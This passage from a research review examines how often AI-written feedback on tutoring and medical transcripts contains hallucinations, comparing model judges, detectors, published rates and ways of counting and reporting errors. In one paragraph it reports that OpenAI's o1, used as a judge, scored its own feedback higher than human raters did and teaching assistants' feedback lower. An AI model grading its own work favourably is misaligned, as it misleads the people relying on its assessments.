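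The published recall of 0.94 can mislead because it measures how often GPT-4 approved feedback without invented faults. GPT-4's overall accuracy of 71% implies that it caught only about half of the 72 responses with invented faults.

Koutcheme and colleagues point out that a judge has to solve the original problem itself. To tell whether a fault is invented, GPT-4 must work out what is wrong with the code, and it may make the same mistake as the model it is judging. In feedback on a transcript, this problem mostly affects claims that need expertise to check. A judge can check whether the tutor said "eighths" by reading the transcript, but it has to do the arithmetic to check whether the tutor accepted a wrong answer.

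Koutcheme and colleagues advise against using such a judge to approve individual pieces of feedback. They consider it more suitable for comparing systems over many pieces, where occasional errors matter less. But errors average out only if they affect all the systems equally. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 scored its own feedback higher than human raters did, and teaching assistants' feedback lower. A larger sample would not remove this bias. o1 also agreed with the three human raters less than they agreed with each other on whether feedback identified the student's errors (kappa of 0.14 to 0.28, compared with 0.44 to 0.46).

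*DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the current version of *Dean of LLM Tutors*, proposes a reviewer that checks feedback before students see it and can send it back for rewriting. The reviewer rates 16 qualities, three of which are types of hallucination: conflicts with the input (the assignment or the student's work), conflicts within the feedback, and conflicts with known facts. A conflict with the input is close to an intrinsic hallucination, while a conflict with known facts is a matter of factuality. None of the three types clearly covers a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as the claim about the student's frustration in comment (c).

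Eight models wrote 200 pieces of feedback on computer science assignments that imitated real students' work, and three researchers labeled the hallucinations in the feedback. The table shows how well several reviewers matched those labels.

| Reviewer | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 80.7% | 0.12 |
| o3-pro, no examples | 83.7% | 0.31 |
| o3-pro, with examples | 86.0% | 0.43 |
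| GPT-4.1, trained on labels | 81.3% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1, trained on labels with explanations | 63.3% | 0.24 |
| Human coders | 89.7% | 0.70 |

Accuracy makes the reviewers look more alike than they are. Most of the labels are "no hallucination," so GPT-4.1 and the coders would agree about 78% of the time by chance. GPT-4.1's accuracy, 80.7%, is barely higher. The figures for human coders come from only 16 pieces of feedback, which the researchers coded independently at the start.

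The best result may also be too favourable. The coders could consult labels from o3 and o3-pro while coding the rest of the feedback, and o3-pro was then the reviewer that agreed with them most on hallucination. Some of this agreement may have come from the coders following the model's labels. Qian and colleagues chose the trained GPT-4.1 for their system because it agreed best with people over all 16 qualities.

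### Summaries of doctor-patient conversations

Summaries of medical consultations are closer to feedback on a transcript in that their source is a conversation. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (BN, Shing and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on two sets of hallucinations.

For the first set of errors, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked out facts from a summary, such as the patient's knee pain, and rewrote the transcript so that nobody mentioned them. The summary stayed the same, so it now contained a known number of unsupported facts. Medical scribes checked the 570 altered transcripts. The second set consisted of natural errors in summaries written by four language models. Scribes labelled these errors as hallucinations, inferences or misunderstandings.

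A good detector should give a worse score to a summary with more errors. The table shows the correlation between each detector's score and the number of errors, where 1 would be perfect.

| Method | Planted | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, which tests sentences for entailment | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| FENICE, which extracts claims and tests them for entailment | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| A model counts hallucinations in response to one prompt | 0.34 | 0.19 |
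| A model checks the summary's facts against the full transcript | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| A model lists the facts in both texts and compares the lists | 0.43 | 0.36 |

FENICE did best on planted errors and almost failed on natural ones. A developer who tested detectors only on planted errors would have chosen the wrong one. Researchers could make the same mistake with feedback if they test a checker only on comments they falsified deliberately, since models' own errors may be less obvious.

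Comparing lists of facts worked better than checking against the full transcript. The researchers had expected the transcript's context to help, and they suggest that a list lets the model focus on the facts that matter. But the best of these scores had a correlation of only 0.36 with natural errors, so it accounted for about 13% of their variation. The natural set was also small, which leaves considerable uncertainty about each figure.

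A list of facts may be less useful for feedback on teaching. It would probably record that the student in the fractions session answered "seven eighths" but omit the question mark after "Eighths", which is the evidence that the student was unsure. The scribes also labeled inferences as errors, along with hallucinations, which is a problem here because good feedback on a lesson has to make some inferences.

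### Judges from 2026

The judges described so far are older models, and recent ones do better. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on a simpler task. Nine language models turned sets of one to nine facts into sentences, in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. The researchers rated the faithfulness of some of these texts from 1 to 5 and compared their ratings with the judges'. The table gives the results for 108 texts not used in writing the judges' prompt.

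| Judge | Weighted kappa | Same score as the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.755 | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.750 | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.739 | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.711 | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.350 | 48.1% |

The first four results are too close to rank on so few texts. They are good, but the task avoids most of what makes feedback hard to check. The source is a handful of explicit facts, so the judge doesn't have to search an hour of speech or decide what a student's hesitation meant. Shin and colleagues' o1 judge did well on customer calls, but its task also left out hard cases, because they had removed the claims that people couldn't agree on.

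DeepSeek's result shows that testing a judge on the texts used to refine its prompt can make it look much more reliable than it is. The researchers had refined the prompt using DeepSeek and a separate set of 540 texts, where its kappa was 0.555. On new texts, its kappa fell to 0.350, while the other judges' results hardly changed or improved slightly.

The choice of judge also affected the study's main finding. Kochelka and colleagues tested whether models are less faithful to facts they have reason to disbelieve by making some of the facts false. In one case, Llama 4 Scout received 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain but wrote the true date, 1620. On the 1-to-5 scale, false facts lowered the average score by 0.049 with Kimi as the judge and by 0.177 with DeepSeek, although both judged the same texts.

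Even Kimi may not be accurate enough to measure such a small effect. It rated texts 0.35 points higher than people did when the facts were true, but only 0.16 points higher when the facts were false. This 0.19-point difference is about four times the effect Kimi was supposed to measure. If judges of feedback are also more lenient towards plausible content, they could overlook invented praise, which is plausible because tutors praise students in most sessions.

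### One repair method, three judges

The study by Mulakkayala and colleagues shows how much a result can depend on the judge. They used a program to find unsupported claims in 916 answers that a detector had flagged. The program then either deleted each claim or tried to rewrite it to agree with the source. Three language models judged whether each answer contained any hallucination before and after these edits.

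| Judge | Original answers | After rewriting | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 93.6% | 65.2% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 91.4% | 70.5% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 99.2% | 97.7% | 95.0% |

Rewriting reduced measured hallucination by 28.4 points with Qwen as the judge, 20.9 with Llama and 1.5 with Gemma. The method could therefore look like a major improvement or nearly useless, depending on the choice of judge. Gemma flagged a problem in almost every answer, which left little room for a measurable improvement.

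Human annotators found hallucinations in 80.8% of the original answers, a lower share than any of the judges did. Of the 176 answers in which the annotators found none, Qwen also found none in 25.6%, Llama in 21.6% and Gemma in 2.3%. These are older models, and newer ones would probably do better. In some of the disagreements, the judge may have caught a hallucination that the annotators missed, as Atasoy and colleagues found when they re-examined disputed labels for news summaries.

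All three judges agreed that both methods helped and that deletion reduced hallucination more than rewriting. Mulakkayala and colleagues trust this order more than the size of any reduction. A lower hallucination rate doesn't mean the answer is more useful. A third method, which replaced unsupported claims with text from the source, once replaced a sentence about a restaurant's atmosphere with a faithful but off-topic one about its menu.

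The rates are high partly because errors on individual claims accumulate across an answer. The program that checked individual claims wrongly flagged about 27% of the claims that the annotators considered sound. The answers averaged between eight and nine claims, so if the errors were independent, the program would wrongly flag at least one claim in more than 90% of completely sound answers. It edited 83.5% of the sound answers.

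A more accurate checker has the same problem to a lesser degree. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compares model judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge, disagreed with the annotator on 10–14% of sentences, depending on the collection. If the errors are independent, a five-sentence comment has a 41–54% chance of at least one label that differs. A school that blocks every comment with a flagged sentence could therefore block many sound ones, especially long ones.

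### Correcting the rate a judge reports

If people have labelled a sample, they can correct a judge's total even when many of its individual labels are wrong. They need to know what share of hallucinations the judge catches and what share of sound claims it wrongly flags:

estimated rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the Brazilian study, GPT-4o with the strict prompt flagged 29.97% of opinions. It caught 90.87% of hallucinations and flagged 21.75% of sound opinions. The estimated hallucination rate is (29.97 − 21.75) / (90.87 − 21.75), or 11.9%, the same as the consultant's figure. The two must match because the catch and false-alarm rates come from the consultant's labels. The formula is useful when GPT-4o, with the same prompt, checks new hearings that nobody has labelled.

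It works only if the judge performs about as well on the new material, and DeepSeek's drop from 0.555 to 0.350 shows this isn't safe to assume. A judge tested on short tutoring sessions may do worse on noisy classroom recordings. People therefore need to label a new sample whenever the transcripts, the feedback model or the judge changes. They should draw it at random from all the claims, including those the judge passed, because a sample of flagged claims can reveal false alarms but not the hallucinations the judge missed.

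## How often is feedback hallucinated, and can the rates be compared?

Published rates of false statements in feedback and similar texts range from 0% to 50%. The studies used different models and different ways of counting. Changing only the unit of scoring can raise the rate for the same feedback from 29% to about 86%. There seems to be no published rate for comments that the leading models of late 2026 write about transcripts. The newest model in a study of such comments is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and that study did not count errors.

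### Errors in feedback on a statistics exam

*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined feedback that GPT-4 wrote on a mock exam at the University of Munich. Seventy students in an introductory statistics course took the 38-exercise exam online, in German, and received 2,389 pieces of feedback. For each answer, the platform sent GPT-4 the exercise, the student's answer, the correct answer and the scoring guidelines.

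One researcher, who also grades the course's real exam, read every piece of feedback and marked any that might mislead or confuse a beginner. A second researcher checked only the marked pieces, so the count leaves out any errors that the first one missed. They found that 167 pieces (6.99%) contained at least one error.

| Common errors | Pieces of feedback |
|---|---|
| Took quartiles from an earlier table instead of the new one | 34 |
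| Treated a yes-or-no variable (any children in the household) as the number of children | 30 |
| Showed one formula for chi-squared while explaining another | 14 |
| Rejected "0.3021 euros" because the model solution said "30 cents" | 10 |
| Confused ordinal with nominal variables | 8 |
| Invented content, such as birds and fish in a table about dogs and cats | Fewer than 5 |

Herklotz and colleagues use "hallucination" only for the invented content, which gives a rate below 0.2%. But if the exercise is part of the source, the errors about quartiles and children are also hallucinations, because the feedback contradicts the exercise. Those two errors alone affected 64 pieces of feedback, or 2.7%. The rate for the same feedback is therefore below 0.2%, at least 2.7%, or 7.0%, depending on the definition.

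This measurement differs from a hallucination rate for feedback on a transcript because GPT-4 was given an answer key and had to compare a short text with it. A model that comments on a tutoring session has no such key and must work out what happened from a long conversation. The key also caused some errors, such as the rejection of "0.3021 euros". Other errors were about statistics rather than what the student had written, so they concern factuality, not faithfulness. The 7% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for feedback on transcripts.

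The rate also depends on how many of the students' answers are correct. GPT-4 made errors in about 11% of its feedback on incorrect answers and 2.6% of its feedback on correct ones. In this exam, 48% of the answers were correct. If 80% had been correct and GPT-4's error rate for each kind of answer had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 4.3%.

### Studies from 2026

In *Quality of Narrative Feedback Generated by a Large Language Model* (Fruitman, Severin and colleagues, 2026), four medical students each worked through five neurology cases by typing questions to a language model. GPT-4o then wrote two pieces of feedback on each of the 20 transcripts, one on the student's questions and one on the diagnosis and plan. A medical education consultant found no medical inaccuracies in the 40 pieces.

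This is encouraging, but here too the prompt helped the model, by including the key points of each case and a summary of the kinds of questions the student had asked. The check also measured medical accuracy rather than faithfulness to the transcript, so feedback such as "You correctly asked about fever" could pass even if the student never asked.

In *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, Nolan and Burke (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o on 12 spoken conversations between medical students and people trained to play a patient with chest pain. One physician transcribed the recordings by hand and another verified the transcripts. The models completed a checklist for each conversation and wrote comments on the student's performance. Three language models and one person reviewed the comments and judged them accurate.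 However, two of those three models had written the comments, and the reviewers were prompted to compare the two sets of feedback, not to look for false statements. The prompt mentions the feedback but not the transcripts.

The checklists roughly indicate how often the models may have misread a conversation. On 55 items about the patient's history, each model's kappa with the physician was 0.89, which implies that the model and the physician disagreed on about 5% of items. On 19 items about the diagnosis, plan and advice, the kappas were 0.62 and 0.64, which implies disagreement on about 15%. These disagreement rates are not hallucination rates, since the physician may have been wrong and some items call for judgment. But a comment that repeats a wrong checklist entry makes a false claim about the conversation.

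*SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues, 2026) provides 564 drafts of college essays with their instructors' comments, and a method for comparing a model's comments with them. The method splits both sets of comments into single points, scores how similar the points are, and pairs each of the model's points with at most one of the instructor's. The pairs give an F1 score, which is 1 if the model makes exactly the instructor's points. None of the 74 combinations of models and settings scored above 0.4.

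SEFORA measures whether a model raises the points an instructor would raise, so a true comment that the instructor didn't make lowers the score just as a false one does. The score therefore doesn't show that 60% of the comments were hallucinated. Such extra comments are often reasonable. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Dai and colleagues in which GPT-4 commented on aspects of student proposals that the instructor had not mentioned, and a human assessor approved 90% of those comments.

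### The published rates

Few studies count false statements in feedback on transcripts, so the table also includes studies of feedback on written work and of notes or summaries based on transcripts. For example, in a 2023 study by Balse and colleagues, GPT-3.5 explained the errors in 30 student programs, and 15 of the explanations contained at least one incorrect statement.

Two other studies concern medical notes. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check 12,999 sentences in 450 notes on mock consultations. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, had specialists review notes that Suki, a commercial program, wrote about 97 real medical visits.

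| Study | Model | Text | Unit of scoring | Partly false text | Who judged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Demszky, 2023 | GPT-3.5 | Comments on lesson transcripts | Comment | Has its own level, "somewhat" | Two teachers | 22% (CLASS), 29% (MQI) |
| Balse and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 | Explanations of errors in student programs | Explanation | Counts as false | Two instructors | 50% |
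| Koutcheme and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | Feedback on student programs | Response | Counts if any fault is invented | One teacher | 48% |
| Jia and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | Feedback on project reports | Sentence | Counts as hallucinated | Two annotators | 23.5% |
| Herklotz and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4 | Feedback on exam answers, with answer key | Piece of feedback | Counts as an error | One researcher; a second checked marked pieces | 7.0% |
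| Fruitman and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4o | Feedback on practice cases, with key points | Piece of feedback | No separate level | One consultant | 0% |
| Fernandes and colleagues, 2024 | ChatGPT | Opinions listed from hearing transcripts | Opinion | No separate level | One consultant | 11.9% |
| Asgari and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4 | Notes on consultation transcripts | Sentence | No separate level | Two doctors; a senior clinician settled disagreements | 1.5% |
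| Palm and colleagues, 2025 | Suki | Notes on medical visits | Note | No separate level | Two specialists | 31% |
| Su and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4o | Nursing notes from human transcripts | Claim | No separate level | GPT-4o | 2.4% |

Han and colleagues published a chart but no overall rate, so their results are missing here. The 2.7% figure for Llama 3.3's reports on psychosis interviews is also hard to compare with the others, because it covers only invented content that affected a score.

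Even a single row can combine very different results. Asgari and colleagues' 1.5% is an average over 18 experiments, most of which tested different prompts or ways of producing the notes. With one prompt, GPT-4 produced 9 hallucinations in 25 notes. When it had to list the facts in each transcript before writing, it produced 54 hallucinations in notes on the same 25 transcripts.

### From sentences to whole messages

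The unit of scoring explains some of the largest gaps in the table. In Jia and colleagues' test set for detectors, about 29% of sentences were hallucinated and the average message had 5.7 sentences. If each sentence independently had a 29% chance of being hallucinated, a message of average length would have about an 86% chance of containing at least one hallucinated sentence (1 − 0.71^5.7).

The true share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster. A confusing report may lead to several false sentences in one message, while a simple report leads to none, so the same number of false sentences affects fewer messages. In the most extreme case, with messages of equal length, 29% would be entirely hallucinated and the rest would contain no false sentences.

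Data on ordinary chatbot conversations show how large this effect can be. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reports hallucinations in 251 of 800 answers (31.4%) from 400 conversations, an average of two answers per conversation. If every conversation had two answers and hallucinations occurred independently, about 53% of conversations would contain at least one, but only 40.8% did.

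The conversion can also show that rates that look far apart are similar. Asgari and colleagues' notes averaged 29 sentences, so at a rate of 1.47% per sentence, about 35% of notes would contain at least one hallucination if the errors were independent. Palm and colleagues found hallucinations in 31% of Suki's notes. The two systems may therefore be about equally reliable, although one published rate is 21 times the other.

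### Partial cases and harmless sentences

A rate can change almost as much depending on how partly false text is counted. On CLASS items, Wang and Demszky's rate is 22% if only the unfaithful comments count, 36% if the "somewhat" faithful ones count too, and 29% if those count as half. On MQI items, including the partial cases raises the rate from 29% to about 40%.

Harmless sentences, such as GPT-4's opening summaries in Jia and colleagues' study, also lower the share of sentences that are hallucinated. If one of the four sentences in a message to a tutor is false, adding two sentences of accurate summary lowers the rate from 25% to 17%, but the tutor still reads the same false sentence. The share of messages with at least one hallucination would not change.

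### How uncertain the rates are

A study can score hundreds of comments and still tell us little if they concern only a few transcripts. Comments on the same transcript share its topic, its speakers and its transcription errors, so each further comment adds less information than a comment on a new transcript would. A common approximation for the number of independent comments that would be equally informative is

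effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *n* is the number of comments, *m* is the number per transcript, and *r* is the correlation between comments on the same transcript.

Wang and Demszky's 216 comments on CLASS items came from 18 lesson segments, 12 on each. The paper doesn't report *r*, so the table shows what several values of *r* would mean for the 22% rate.

| Assumed correlation | Effective number of comments | Approximate 95% interval |
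|---|---|---|
| 0 | 216 | 16–28% |
| 0.1 | 103 | 14–30% |
| 0.3 | 50 | 11–33% |

Fruitman and colleagues' finding of zero errors in 40 pieces of feedback needs the same caution. If the 40 pieces were independent, the true error rate could still be as high as 7% at the 95% confidence level. If the two pieces on each transcript were always both right or both wrong, there would be only 20 independent observations and the limit would be 14%. The study had only four students, so the uncertainty could be greater still.

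Errors can also cluster by task. In the Munich exam, 13 of the 38 exercises produced no errors, while two produced 64 of the 167 errors. Treating all 2,389 pieces of feedback as independent gives an interval of about 6–8% for the error rate. Without those two exercises, the rate would have been about 4.6%, below that interval. More students taking the same exam would not solve this problem, because the exam would still have only 38 exercises.

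Researchers can estimate the uncertainty better by resampling whole transcripts. They draw transcripts at random, with repeats allowed, until they have as many as the original study. They keep all the feedback on each one, calculate the rate, and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these rates is the 95% confidence interval. This method works poorly with only a handful of transcripts. If the same few tasks or speakers appear in many transcripts, researchers have to allow for that too.

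### How often do people make the same errors?

A 10% hallucination rate might be unacceptable if human coaches make false statements in 1% of their comments, but an improvement if they do so in 20%. Nobody seems to have published a count of hallucinations in human feedback on transcripts that uses the same criteria applied to models. The closest evidence comes from medical notes.

Palm and colleagues had physicians write notes on the same 97 visits as Suki, using the same recordings and transcripts. The physicians had not been at the visits. Two specialists then reviewed each pair of notes without knowing who or what had written them. They found hallucinations in 20% of the physicians' notes and 31% of Suki's. Without the human baseline, a reader might take the whole 31% as a problem specific to AI.

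The specialists also rated Suki's notes as more thorough and less succinct. If those notes contained more statements, the difference in errors per statement may be smaller than the difference per note. The human baseline is narrow, because one physician wrote all the human notes in each of the five specialties. Some of the researchers worked for Suki's maker.

Asgari and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's, but fewer omissions. All of these researchers worked for Tortus, which develops such software. The two studies differ on whether people or models hallucinate more in notes, but both found hallucinations in notes written by people.

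Studies of feedback offer less evidence. Chen and colleagues had nine teaching assistants and OpenAI's o1 comment on students' answers, and raters scored the comments without knowing their source. On a scale from 0 to 10, o1 averaged 8.50 and the assistants ranged from 5.97 to 9.63. These scores measure overall quality and don't provide a hallucination rate, because even the criterion that covers false praise gives 0 both to false praise and to feedback that mentions nothing the student got right. Chen and colleagues also describe a comparison by Steiss and colleagues of feedback on 200 school essays, in which experienced educators were modestly more accurate than GPT-3.5. Fruitman and colleagues collected 100 pieces of feedback from human experts but report a medical accuracy check only for the model's feedback.

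A direct test would have coaches and a model comment on the same transcripts. Raters who don't know whether a coach or the model wrote each comment would then label every claim, and the researchers would compare hallucination rates per claim and per comment.

### What a study should report

For other people to use a hallucination rate, the study needs to report at least the following:

- **The model and its input.** This includes the version, the prompt, and any answer key or checklist that the model received with the transcript.
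- **The definition.** Readers need to know whether false implications, irrelevant comments and factual errors about the subject count, and whether raters used the transcript or the recording.
- **The counts.** The study should give the number of claims with each label, the number of comments with at least one hallucination, and the number of missing comments. If it uses a partial level, it should report that level separately.
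- **The sample.** This means the number of transcripts, speakers and comments per transcript, how the researchers chose them, and an interval that allows for clustering.
- **The raters.** The study should say who they were, how well they agreed before discussion, and whether they saw an AI's verdict first. If a model was the judge, the study should give its catch and false-alarm rates on a sample that people labelled.

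A study can report most of this in a few sentences. In an invented example, a model wrote 200 comments on 50 randomly chosen tutoring transcripts, and no comments were missing. The comments made 640 claims, of which the transcripts supported 602, contradicted 14, and neither supported nor contradicted 24. Thirty comments (15%, with a 95% interval of 9–21% from resampling transcripts) contained at least one hallucinated claim. Another researcher could compare these results with those of a study that counted either claims or comments, and could leave out the 24 unsupported claims if that study had left out such claims.
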